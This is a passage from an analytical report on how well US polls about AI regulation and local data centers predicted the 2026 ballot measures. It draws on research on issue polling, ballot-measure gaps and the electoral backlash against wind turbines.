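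The institute also states that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question on which 47% of all voters accepted one, so they must come from a different question or set of choices.

### Safety against innovation

Polls about AI policy show the same difference between questions that include a trade-off and questions that don't. Most questions about regulation don't ask people to give anything up, including the one behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

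The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg asked both kinds of question in one survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their bare question was "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was clearly above the midpoint of 4 in every country, and agreement was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

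They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each participant compared nine pairs of regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The regulations varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
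- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Before each set, people read a short text on both the benefits and the risks of AI in that field.

Averaged over all the pairs, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This difference of 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either other feature.

When people had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly six in ten chose safety, a wider margin than 12 points. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice and each proposal had an even chance. If *q* is the share who chose safety in the other 57% of pairs, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *q* = 0.56, and *q* is about 0.61.

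A clear majority chose safety, but four in ten people chose innovation. This split doesn't show up when people are asked only whether AI requires regulation, a question that invites agreement and mentions no tradeoff. The difference is clearest in China, which was among the countries that agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but was the only one where the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Many Chinese respondents apparently want AI regulation that promotes AI.

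The experiment is a limited test of how much people would sacrifice for safety. Both proposals in every pair were regulations, so nobody could choose to have none. However, people also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Losing "innovation" is also abstract, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell anyone that safer rules would mean fewer jobs, slower medical research or higher prices, as a politician opposed to the rules would.

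### Local costs against China

American pollsters often name a rival instead. The Rainey Center told voters that if the United States doesn't build enough data centers, technology companies may build them in other countries, including China. Voters then chose between two statements:

- The country should remove obstacles to building data centers at home, "even if it increases local electricity demand".
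- The country should "prioritize local concerns about electricity and water use", even if that means "more data centers are built overseas".

In May 2026, 48% chose local concerns and 28% chose building at home. The 20-point lead had doubled since February. If anything, the question favored building, because its introduction mentioned only the danger of not building, and "increases local electricity demand" is a mild way to describe a higher power bill. Republicans split evenly at 39% each, while Democrats chose local concerns by 55% to 22%.

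A June poll by Noble Predictive Insights had a similar result. According to Power 107's *Poll*, Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41% saying that competing with China mattered most and 44% saying the costs were not worth the strain. Harris voters favored the second view by 63% to 19%. Mike Noble, the firm's founder, said only 29% thought data centers were important for national security in the race with China.

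In the Rainey Center's own poll, the China argument did much worse when voters weighed it against other priorities. A warning that China would win the AI race without American data centers, read aloud by itself, made voters more favorable by a net 30 points. When the same voters ranked seven priorities for data centers, beating China came last, with 10% putting it first and 36% putting it at the bottom. Protecting local land, water and natural resources came first.

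## How well issue polls predicted votes before 2026

A vote can change a law or remove a politician, while an answer to a poll can't, even if the question mentions a drawback. Americans have voted for decades on subjects that pollsters also ask about, such as guns, abortion and the minimum wage. Comparing the results with the polls shows how much of the support in a poll usually turns into votes.

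### Two hundred ballot measures

Jonathan Robinson, of the voter-data firm Catalist, and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw made the broadest comparison of polls and votes. They matched the results of statewide ballot measures since 1958 with polls on the same subjects. Pollsters had rarely asked about a measure's subject in the state that voted on it, so the researchers estimated each state's opinion from national polls. They modeled how opinion varied with people's race, gender, education and type of neighborhood, and with the character of their state, then applied those patterns to each state's actual population (Morris 2021, *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*).

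This gave them about 200 pairs of support estimates and results. Robinson discussed the findings in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, an interview with Grossmann (2022). The correlation between estimates and results was between 0.6 and 0.7, so estimated opinion accounts for roughly 36% to 49% of the variation in results. Polls are therefore a decent guide to which proposals will do better than others.

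Issue polls are a worse guide to how many people will vote for a proposal. Proposals that had very large majorities in polls had much smaller ones at the ballot box. This was true of liberal proposals, such as gun control and higher minimum wages, and of conservative ones, such as requiring a parent's consent before a minor's abortion. The difference was smallest on subjects that divided the public about evenly. In Robinson's main example, the model estimated that 86% of people in Nevada supported background checks on all gun sales. In 2016, 50.4% of the state's voters approved a measure to require them, about 35 points less.

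Support shrank for both liberal and conservative measures, so the cause can't simply be that pollsters interview too many liberals. Morris considers a related explanation, that polls cover all adults, who are a little more liberal than voters. That could explain why gun measures fell short, but parental consent should then have done better at the ballot box than in the polls, and it did worse.

Another possible cause is regression to the mean. Every estimate contains some error, and the proposals that look most popular are more likely than others to have support that the model overstated. Their results would fall short even if voters didn't mind change. Morris reports that the estimates also understated support for unpopular proposals, which fits this explanation, but there can't be many such cases because about 90% of the measures had majority support in the polls. Polls also don't exaggerate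 every majority, since presidential polls tend to understate the dominant party's support in a state.

### Why majorities shrink

Robinson, Sides and Warshaw suspected status quo bias, the tendency of voters to reject change on a ballot even when polls show support for it. People answering a typical poll question say whether they like a policy, while people voting on a ballot measure decide whether it should replace the present law and are responsible for the result.

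Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) describe two sets of experiments on question wording in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates*. In May 2020, about 3,000 people answered different versions of questions on health care and paid family leave. One version asked whether they would support a government-run health care system that insured everyone, and another asked whether they would support "changing from the current system" to one. In May 2022, about 6,000 people answered questions on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and marijuana. They saw an ordinary poll question, a question that stressed the change, or wording like that of a ballot measure.

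Robinson told Grossmann that stressing the change lowered support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favor. Ballot language sometimes lowered support just as much. But the effects did not always go in the expected direction, and Robinson and colleagues concluded that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap.

Opposing arguments may explain more. In *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2018) think voters give more weight to negative arguments than to positive ones, and they reject the idea that uninformed voters default to "no". In their two survey experiments, arguments against a measure increased "no" votes, but arguments for it did not increase "yes" votes.

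The two explanations are hard to separate. Robinson's respondents became less supportive without reading any opposing argument, which suggests that some people dislike change itself. But the word "changing" may also have made them think of risks, as Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers would predict.

Real campaigns seem to reduce support. The political scientist Arthur Lupia told Canadian legislators, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that support for "yes" falls in almost all referendum campaigns after the announcement. A study of carbon taxes, quoted on the blog Jabberwocking, found lower support among people in Washington State, who had lived through two real campaigns on a carbon tax, than among people considering a hypothetical one. The surveys correctly showed that liberals liked the tax more, but the researchers warned that surveys may not reliably predict the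 number of votes.

Status quo bias could help either side of a data center vote, because a town that bans data centers changes its law to keep its landscape as it is. Robinson described a similar ambiguity over a proposed abortion-rights measure in Michigan. The measure looked like a change until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Supporters could then argue that they were restoring what people were used to. Opponents of data centers can make a similar argument, so support for a ban may not fall the way support for "yes" usually does.

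### Polls on the measures themselves

The comparisons so far rely mostly on general policy questions, but some pollsters ask how people will vote on a particular measure. In 2011, before Ohio voted on a law limiting public employees' collective bargaining, the political scientist Dan Hopkins analyzed 438 such questions for The American Prospect. Pollsters had asked them between 2003 and 2010 about upcoming statewide measures.

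The average difference between a poll and the outcome was 7.8 points. Sampling error would account for only a small part of that, since it would produce an average error of about 1.6 points in a simple random sample of 600 people. One Ohio poll showed opponents of the law ahead by 56% to 36%, a lead that a 10-point swing would have erased. In 26.5% of the polls Hopkins collected, the error was larger than 10 points.

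The errors ran in both directions. Polls understated the vote for bans on same-sex marriage by an average of 8.3 points, compared with polls on other subjects. They also understated support for restricting immigration and for loosening marijuana laws. On most other subjects, including education and taxes, Hopkins found no large bias either way. He suggests that some voters did not want to seem homophobic, anti-immigrant or pro-marijuana to an interviewer. Polls on gambling showed no such bias, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

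Embarrassment probably has little effect on polls about data centers, since few people would be ashamed to tell an interviewer that they don't want one nearby. It matters more that a poll can ask about the right measure and still miss by 8 points in a typical case. A local measure that leads 54% to 46% is therefore far from certain to pass, even if the poll's stated margin of error is ±3.

Hopkins's average is much smaller than the 35-point gap in Nevada, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Nevada was an unusually large miss. General questions sometimes predict votes well. The Fulcrum points out that 86% of Maine's voters approved a ban on foreign spending in elections, after a 2022 national survey had found 79% in favor of one. It also counts the minimum wage as a polling success because measures to raise it have passed. Passing is an easier test than matching the support found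 in polls, and Robinson found that minimum wage measures passed with much less support than polls had suggested.

### The dispute over background checks

Gun background checks became the main test of whether issue polls can be trusted. In 2022, Nate Cohn of The New York Times compared national polls with ballot measures on the issue in four Democratic-leaning states. Most polls found that 80% to 90% of voters supported background checks for all gun buyers, but the "yes" votes ranged from 48% to 63%, a shortfall of 17 to 42 points.

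The Democratic pollster Mark Mellman, who had polled for the Nevada measure, disagreed. In *Polls vs. initiative results* (2022), he noted that three of the four measures had passed and gave three reasons why the votes were a poor measure of opinion on background checks.

Mellman's best evidence concerns the ballot text. Pollsters asked whether people supported background checks on all potential buyers, including at gun shows, while Nevadans voted on whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" to prohibit certain transfers "except in certain circumstances". When his firm tested several legal descriptions of one measure, support varied by 25 points. An effect that large could explain most of the Nevada gap, but he doesn't say how the official text compared with the others.

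Labels on genetically modified food are a similar case. Polls found that 89% to 95% of people wanted them, but voters in Washington State rejected a measure to require them. Polls with wording closer to the ballot's found support between 45% and 66%, which at least showed that the measure could lose.

Mellman also blames the campaigns. Opponents can defeat a popular idea by persuading voters that the particular measure is flawed. In Nevada, they said the measure would criminalize lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip, although the text exempted such loans. In Washington, opponents of food labels ran ads saying that the measure didn't go far enough.

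His last reason is identity. More than half of Nevada's electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, and the measure would be at risk if they saw the vote as an expression of who they were. Robinson cited a consistent finding by Cohn that in Maine, local results on a gun measure followed the presidential vote more closely than congressional results did.

Cohn and Mellman disagree less about the facts than about whether the poll or the vote better represents public opinion. Robinson suspects that the truth lies somewhere between the two. We don't need to settle this to predict whether a measure will pass. Mellman defends issue polls by arguing that legal wording, attack ads and party loyalty pull the vote away from opinion on the idea. If he is right, a question about the idea alone is a poor way to forecast the vote.

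### Wind turbines and a general election

A ballot measure puts one subject to every voter, but in an election for office, a local project matters only if it changes whom people vote for or whether they vote. Stokes measured such an effect in Ontario, Canada, in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2015; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2016).

In 2009, Ontario's governing Liberal Party passed the Green Energy Act, which offered developers long-term contracts for renewable power and removed local planning authority over the projects. In a representative poll in June 2010, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. But more than 50 anti-wind groups organized against the Liberals. In the 2011 election, the party fell one seat short of a majority.

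Comparing places with and without an unpopular facility usually proves little, because developers and governments avoid towns that are likely to resist. But in Ontario, communities could neither refuse turbines nor ask for them, and developers chose sites where the wind was strong and they could get land. Stokes treated this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control divide places almost at random.

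She mapped every proposed and operating turbine and matched the map to election results and census data for each precinct. She then estimated the effect in two ways:

- The fixed-effects method compares changes in each precinct's vote over time, so lasting differences between precincts can't distort the result.
- The instrumental-variable method uses wind speed to predict where turbines would go, and measures the effect through that prediction. This removes the influence of other things that attracted developers to a place, provided that windiness affected votes only through turbines.

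The Liberals' vote share fell by 4–10% in precincts with a proposed or operating turbine, compared with similar precincts without one. The effect persisted 3 kilometers (about two miles) away and cost the party an estimated 6,050 votes. Most of the loss came from existing voters who changed their vote, and little came from new voters turning out.

The national Liberal Party, which had no power over the policy, lost few votes in the same places, so these precincts were probably not just drifting away from the Liberals. Other complaints about the provincial government, which may have been more common in windy rural areas, could still explain the provincial party's losses.

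It is also unclear whether those votes kept the Liberals from winning the missing seat, though the media blamed rural anger over wind power. Either way, the government responded by effectively halting new turbines. A small number of people living near the turbines had helped change a policy that nine in ten supported.

The 2010 poll included a local question, since "in their region" is much like the "in your area" of American data center polls. Despite this wording, the poll gave no warning, because a sample of the whole province would include few people who would ever live within 3 kilometers of a turbine.

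### Salience and strength of feeling

A popular policy can lose votes because its opponents care about it more than its supporters do. Pollsters call this salience, meaning how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Most supporters of wind power vote on the economy, health care or their usual party, while someone who lives near a planned turbine may vote on the turbine.

Suppose 8,000 of a district's 10,000 voters favor a wind farm and 2,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents change their vote over it, the governing party gains 80 votes and loses 200. With 80% in favor, the party loses votes overall if opponents are more than four times as likely as supporters to change their vote over the issue. With 90% in favor, the threshold is nine times.

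Most polls on data centers record only whether people support or oppose one. Some also record how strongly. Strength of feeling is a useful clue, but it differs from salience. Someone who strongly opposes a local data center can still vote for a candidate who welcomes it because she cares more about abortion or taxes.

Voters often support candidates they disagree with on major issues. Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* reports that 31% of Donald Trump's supporters in 2020 thought newcomers from other countries strengthened American society, and 23% of Joe Biden's supporters wanted a smaller government with fewer services. If this many voters disagree with their candidate on such prominent issues, a candidate's position on data centers will usually lose him few votes.

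Salience matters less on a ballot measure, because people who hardly care about the subject still see it on the ballot. Strength of feeling matters more, since weak supporters were the most likely to stop supporting a measure in Robinson's experiments. Salience still affects who turns out, especially if the measure is the only thing on the ballot.

### "More or less likely to vote for"

Pollsters often try to measure an issue's effect on an election by asking about it directly, for example whether a candidate's support for a data center would make people more or less likely to vote for him. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found nearly 200 questions about attitude change in American polls from 2017 and 2018, and recommended abandoning them.

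In 2017, four women accused Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for Senate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct toward them when they were underage. A pollster asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Hardly anyone could have liked Moore better because of the allegations, and Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. They call it response substitution when people answer the question they would like to have been asked.

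Even an honest respondent would find the question difficult. To say correctly whether a candidate's position raises or lowers her support, she has to compare her support when she knows the position with what it would be if she didn't, although she has experienced only one of these situations.

Graham and Coppock checked people's answers against randomized experiments. One experiment concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some respondents said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Others read a description of Cornish that included or omitted the accusation at random, then rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to support him.

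| Respondents | Answer to "more or less likely" | Actual effect on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% less likely | +0.02 |
| Republicans | 57% no change, 24% less likely | −2.01 |

Answers to the direct question suggested that Cornish had lost support among Democrats, but in the experiment he lost support only among Republicans. He had little Democratic support to lose. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question, but errors like this were common. Across 20 comparisons, answers to such questions pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment 12 times, more than the 10 expected from guessing. The paper's later *Errata* did not change that count.

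Letting people rate the candidate first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 points, which supports the idea that they had been using the question to give their overall opinion. Graham and Coppock also propose asking two questions instead, first how much people support the candidate and then how they would have answered if they had not known the information. This method gave the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. It still understated the loss among Republicans in the Cornish case (−1.07), so it measures people's beliefs about the effect, which can be wrong.

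A Democrat who would never vote for a Republican can truthfully say that his support for a data center makes her "less likely" to vote for him, but he has not lost a vote. The Rainey Center's question about recycled water has the same weakness. A pollster could instead describe two candidates, vary at random which of them supports the data center, and ask people to choose between them.

### Features that should predict a vote

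The older evidence suggests four features that should make a question a better forecast:

- It asks about a specific proposal. For a ballot measure, that means the official text, since Mellman found differences of up to 25 points between descriptions of a single measure. For a project, it means the site, the size and the developer's offer.
- It offers a forced choice. A ballot has no "neither", though voters can leave a question blank. A neutral option is useful for finding people without a firm view, but the pollster should then ask which way they lean, because Robinson's results suggest that people who are unsure about a change are more likely to reject it.
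- It includes arguments from both sides. Opposing arguments do most of the work in Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz's experiments, so a question that gives only the case in favor should overstate the vote.
- It samples likely voters in the place concerned. A county's referendum depends on the county's voters, and the Ontario poll missed the people whose votes had changed.

The evidence is strongest for specific wording and weakest for the forced choice, because Robinson and colleagues varied the answer format in only one of their two sets of experiments. The advice on sampling rests partly on arithmetic, but it is hard to follow. As Pew notes, an election poll has to represent people who will vote, a group that doesn't exist until the election. This is especially hard for a local measure in a year without a major election, when few people vote and the most motivated are overrepresented.

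Getting the balance of parties right matters less. Pew reweighted its 2020 surveys so that Biden led by 12 points instead of his actual 4.4, and answers to 48 issue questions changed by less than 1 point on average and by at most 3. In POLITICO's July 2026 poll, Harris and Trump voters were 20 points apart on data centers, so if 4 in every 100 respondents were Harris voters who should have been Trump voters, the overall figure would be off by only 0.8 points.

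Timing matters too, because a poll taken before the campaign can't include arguments that nobody has made yet. *The dynamics of public opinion in direct democracy campaigns* tracked opinion day by day during the campaigns for two Californian votes on sports betting and two Swiss referendums.

Few polls about data centers have more than one or two of these features. Gallup's local question forces a choice, but it describes no particular project, and Gallup asked it of adults nationwide. The AI Policy Institute interviewed likely voters, but its sample was also national. A local question should still predict a vote on a nearby data center better than a national question does, because it is closer to the decision voters face. It should be a poor predictor of elections for office, where voters weigh data centers against everything else they care about.

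## What the votes of 2026 show

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections for Congress, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the results for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Opponents of data centers needed a "yes" on measures that proposed a limit and a "no" on measures that would have allowed or endorsed a data center.

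| What voters decided | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, in some cases only on large data centers | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |
| Advisory question in favor of data centers | 7 | Failed |
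| Rezoning, or a new permitted use, for particular sites | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |

Only five of the 41 votes were full bans, nine were advisory questions with no legal force, and several left existing projects alone. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

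Six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, describes as the country's first referendum against data centers. The city now needs voters' approval to create a tax district worth $10 million or more to help finance a development. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers, and only voters can lift the ban. As of mid-November, voters had chosen limits in 46 of 47 measures, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

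The industry then won two votes on December 1, when Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures for up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That brings the record for the year to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on large data centers on December 15.

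### Vote shares and two-way shares

Gallup and Change Research asked people about a data center in their area. The table shows the share of the vote that went to the side favoring limits in seven places, which is the closest we have to actual voters' answers to that question.

| Place | Date | Measure | Share for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | Voter approval for large tax districts | 66% |
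| Monterey Park, California | June | Permanent ban | 88% |
| Trenton, Ohio | November | Ban on large data centers | 80% |
| Piqua, Ohio | November | Ban | about 67% |
| Perry, Ohio | November | Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | over 87% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | November | Rezoning of four sites (voters said no) | about 80% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | November | Extra review of large projects | 24% |

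Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the Port Washington count as 2,710 to 1,371, and Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives Monterey Park's as 10,321 to 1,362. The Trenton result comes from Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, and the other three Ohio results come from The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Harwood voted 325 to 105 against the review requirement, according to Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across all the November measures sided against data centers.

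A ballot has no neutral option, so the fair comparison is with poll results that count only respondents who took a side. By that measure, 72% were opposed in both Gallup's and Change Research's local questions in the spring of 2026, 5 points below the combined November vote for limits. In POLITICO's January question about a data center within three miles, 43% were opposed. If the vote had matched that figure, limits would have lost in most places.

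The next table treats five poll results as forecasts. The third column shows how far each one missed, on average, in the six places where limits won, and the fourth shows the same average with Harwood included.

| Question | Opposed, two-way | Average miss, six places | With Harwood | Defeats for limits expected on November 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, local, March | 72% | 10 points | 15 points | fewer than 1 |
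| Change Research, local, April | 72% | 10 points | 15 points | fewer than 1 |
| Change Research, national, April | 60% | 18 points | 21 points | about 6 |
| Economist/YouGov, national, August | 72% | 10 points | 15 points | fewer than 1 |
| POLITICO, local, January | 43% | 35 points | 33 points | about 29 |

The last column uses all the November votes, including those in places with no published share. Wilmington held four of the 41 votes, so the measures came from about 38 places. Hopkins found that polls on statewide measures missed by an average of 7.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.8 points if the errors follow a bell curve. Limits forecast to get 72% would then lose about once in 80 votes, when the forecast was at least 22 points too high. They lost in one of the 38 places. Local votes probably vary more than statewide ones, so the expected number of defeats is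 somewhat higher than the table shows, but the record still fits a forecast of 72% far better than one of 43%.

Change Research asked the same voters about the country and about their local area in the same words, and the local result was 8 points closer to the votes. That is the best evidence that local questions predict local votes better than national ones do. But an August Economist/YouGov question about whether new data centers were good or bad for the country predicted the votes as well as either local question. By August, most people with an opinion opposed data centers regardless of location, and a pollster could have forecast 40 of the 41 results without asking about the respondent's neighborhood.

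POLITICO missed partly because it asked too early. Its two-way share rose to 63% by July, which would have correctly predicted every known result except Harwood's. But that was still 14 points below the combined November vote, so POLITICO probably did make data centers look more acceptable than voters found them by including them in a list of ordinary building projects.

### Where there was a vote at all

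These 38 places were not a random sample of American towns. According to Mahoney, citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and petitions need organizers. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, so Joplin never voted. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax breaks. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that opponents were challenging, which made a vote unnecessary.

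Even some of the measures that favored data centers came from opponents. In Wilmington, the city had already approved the rezoning of four parcels, and residents gathered signatures for a vote to overturn it because they expected to win. The Highland County Press instead describes the city's leaders as asking voters to rezone the parcels.

Global Strategy Group's April poll gives a rough idea of how much this selection matters. Among people with an opinion of data centers, voters in rural counties with disputed projects were about 10 points more negative than voters nationally. If the gap between the towns that voted in November and other towns was as large, a typical American town would have voted about 67% for limits, compared with 77% in the towns that voted. That would still be a comfortable win, but it is a guess, because it applies a gap that one poll found in rural counties to towns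 and suburbs.

Ohio held 21 of the measures, more than half, and already had 125 local moratoriums. It also provides the best match between a poll and the votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In the Ohio places with known results, between 67% and more than 87% of voters backed limits. The poll asked about a statewide pause, and most of the Ohio measures were permanent local rules, but the pollsters interviewed Ohioans a month before the vote.

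Opinion also moved between the spring polls and November. Annenberg's two-way share rose from 70% in the spring to 81% in the summer. A forecast from the summer figure would have been 4 points above the combined November vote, while the spring polls were 5 points below it. The spring polls may have come close partly because two errors offset each other, as opposition kept growing after the interviews but some of that growth did not appear in the vote.

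Turnout also separates votes from polls, though it seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The village of Wrightstown, Wisconsin, voted by a large majority against data centers in an advisory question in August, and many voters said the question was the main reason they had come out for the primary, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*. A poll of all adults would include a larger share of people less interested in the question. In November, however, people came to vote for Congress and the data center question was on the same ballot, and limits did about as well as they had in the spring. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of midterm voters in its exit polls opposed a data center in their community, so the voters resembled the adults in the polls on this subject.

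The text of a measure can also persuade voters. Monterey Park presented its ban as a way to protect air quality, drinking water and public health and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. That is a stronger argument than any in Gallup's question, and it may explain why Monterey Park's result was 16 points above Gallup's figure. The ban had other advantages too. The city council had voted unanimously to put it on the ballot after months of argument over one proposed building, and the developer withdrew that proposal.

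A measure's strictness predicts its result poorly. Perry's rule requires developers who take tax breaks to back their revenue promises with a bond. Someone who welcomes data centers could easily vote for it, and it got more than 87% of the vote. Monterey Park's outright ban did just as well, while Piqua's did 20 points worse. With so few published vote shares, differences between the towns may matter more than differences between the measures.

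### Simulated respondents

None of the polls compared here surveyed the voters of one particular town, and polling 38 towns separately would be expensive. Some researchers now ask a language model to answer as if it were a person of a given age, party and place, which costs almost nothing. The UVA researchers tried this with their question about tax rebates, and the output pointed to a possible flaw in the question. But simulation is a poor substitute for a poll. A model's information about public opinion comes from text written before its training ended, and POLITICO's measure of local opposition rose 13 points in six months. Simulating 10,000 people instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because all the answers share the model's errors, and the usual margin of error measures only random sampling error. A model could also be right about Ohio but have no information about the mailers in Harwood.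 A model with access to local news might forecast a vote well, but that would be a forecast rather than a poll, best judged by recording its predictions for places such as Hollis and Mandan before they vote.

### "Yes" wins and "no" wins

On November 3, limits won 27 of the 28 votes in which they needed a "yes" and all 13 in which they needed a "no". There was little sign that voters tend to reject whatever a ballot proposes, which would make limits do worse when they need a "yes".

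The vote shares support the same conclusion, though with less data. In its five known wins, "yes" averaged about 78%, from 66% in Port Washington to 88% in Monterey Park. In its only known win, in Wilmington, "no" got about 80%. A status quo bias large enough to explain Nevada's 35-point shortfall on background checks would have defeated most of the bans. Any votes the bans lost to this bias were too few to show up in these results.

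Robinson, Sides and Warshaw may still be right about status quo bias. A ban changes the law but keeps the town as it is, while a rezoning changes both. Voters who dislike change in their surroundings would vote for a ban and against a rezoning, which is what almost every town did. Voters who dislike data centers would do the same. The November results therefore rule out a strong attachment to existing *law*, but they don't show which of the other two motives voters had.

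A cleaner test would use towns that already have a data center, where a vote to keep things as they are is a vote to leave it alone. The two places where the industry's side won fit this idea. Harwood's council had approved a data center more than a year before the vote, and Clarksville's was under construction. Port Washington doesn't fit, because a large campus was already under construction when residents voted two to one to restrict future projects.

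Ashville, Ohio, is harder to classify because accounts of the vote differ. Rogelberg writes that residents voted to block a campus entirely, although it was already under construction. Bonatesta writes that they took the smaller step of rejecting a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX. Either way, residents still opposed the project after construction had begun.

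### Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent professional review of large industrial projects, more public information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence. The measure covered other businesses as well as data centers, and it would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, is building there. Newsweek's headline said that Harwood had voted "in favor of data centers", but the vote was not on whether to allow them. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure as too expensive for a city of Harwood's size.

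A resident could dislike data centers and agree with Hankey about the cost. She would have counted as an opponent in Gallup's poll but on the industry's side in the vote.

The campaign against the measure was also well organized. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the regional chamber of commerce joined a group of residents to pay for mailers urging a "no" vote. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said the ballot summary had been rewritten to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and that he would probably have voted "no" himself if he had read nothing else. He is not neutral, but his account matches Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz's finding that arguments against a measure move more votes than arguments for it. Only 430 people voted, so a few mailings could reach all of them.

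In Clarksville, too, the question on the ballot differed from the one in the polls. In July the city council had approved two ordinances, one allowing up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and improvements and the other up to $5 billion for land. Both came with an agreement under which the company makes payments to the city in place of taxes. Opponents collected 425 signatures to put each ordinance to a vote. McCauley notes that the measures concerned the financing, not whether the data center would be built. By December, voters who disliked the data center could reasonably conclude that it would be built anyway and that the payments were worth having.

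That reading fits self-interest, since rejection would have risked the money without clearly removing the burden, but the result alone doesn't show why people voted as they did. In Clarksville, opponents were organized enough to force a vote and still lost it, so selection doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Both exceptions are in strongly Republican states, but most of the difference between towns must have come from something other than party. *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults from July and August in which 60% would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, including 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. On those figures, an entirely Republican town would be only 14 points less hostile than an entirely Democratic one, while the vote shares ranged from 24% to 88%. Other possible causes of the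 difference include the wording of the measure, the campaign and the project itself. Voters in Kansas, another Republican state, approved three partial bans.

### Local officials

Some voters also removed officials who had approved a project. In April, days after the city council of Festus, Missouri, approved an agreement for a $6 billion data center, all four council members running for reelection lost. Tomich (2026), in *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*, attributes the result to a surge in turnout and widespread frustration with how the council had handled the approval. In November, Piqua's voters used a recall to remove the mayor, the vice-mayor and a third commissioner, all of whom had backed a data center for Meta a year earlier.

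Data centers could decide these elections because most residents hear about few of their city council's decisions, and the council had just made one they did hear about. Residents knew who had voted for the project and could vote them out. The precincts with wind turbines in Stokes's study are a close parallel, except that voters in Ontario could only punish the provincial government as a whole.

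Festus also shows how hard it is to separate dislike of a building from anger at the way officials approved it. Harwood residents said they had been blindsided too, and Wolsink and others found the same resentment around wind farms. A resident who would have accepted the project after an open process may still vote against the council.

Two cities don't show how often council members lose their seats over a data center. Reporters cover those losses much more than they cover members who approve a data center and win reelection. To find the rate, someone would have to list every council that approved a large data center before a 2026 election and count how many of its members were reelected.

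### Governors and Congress

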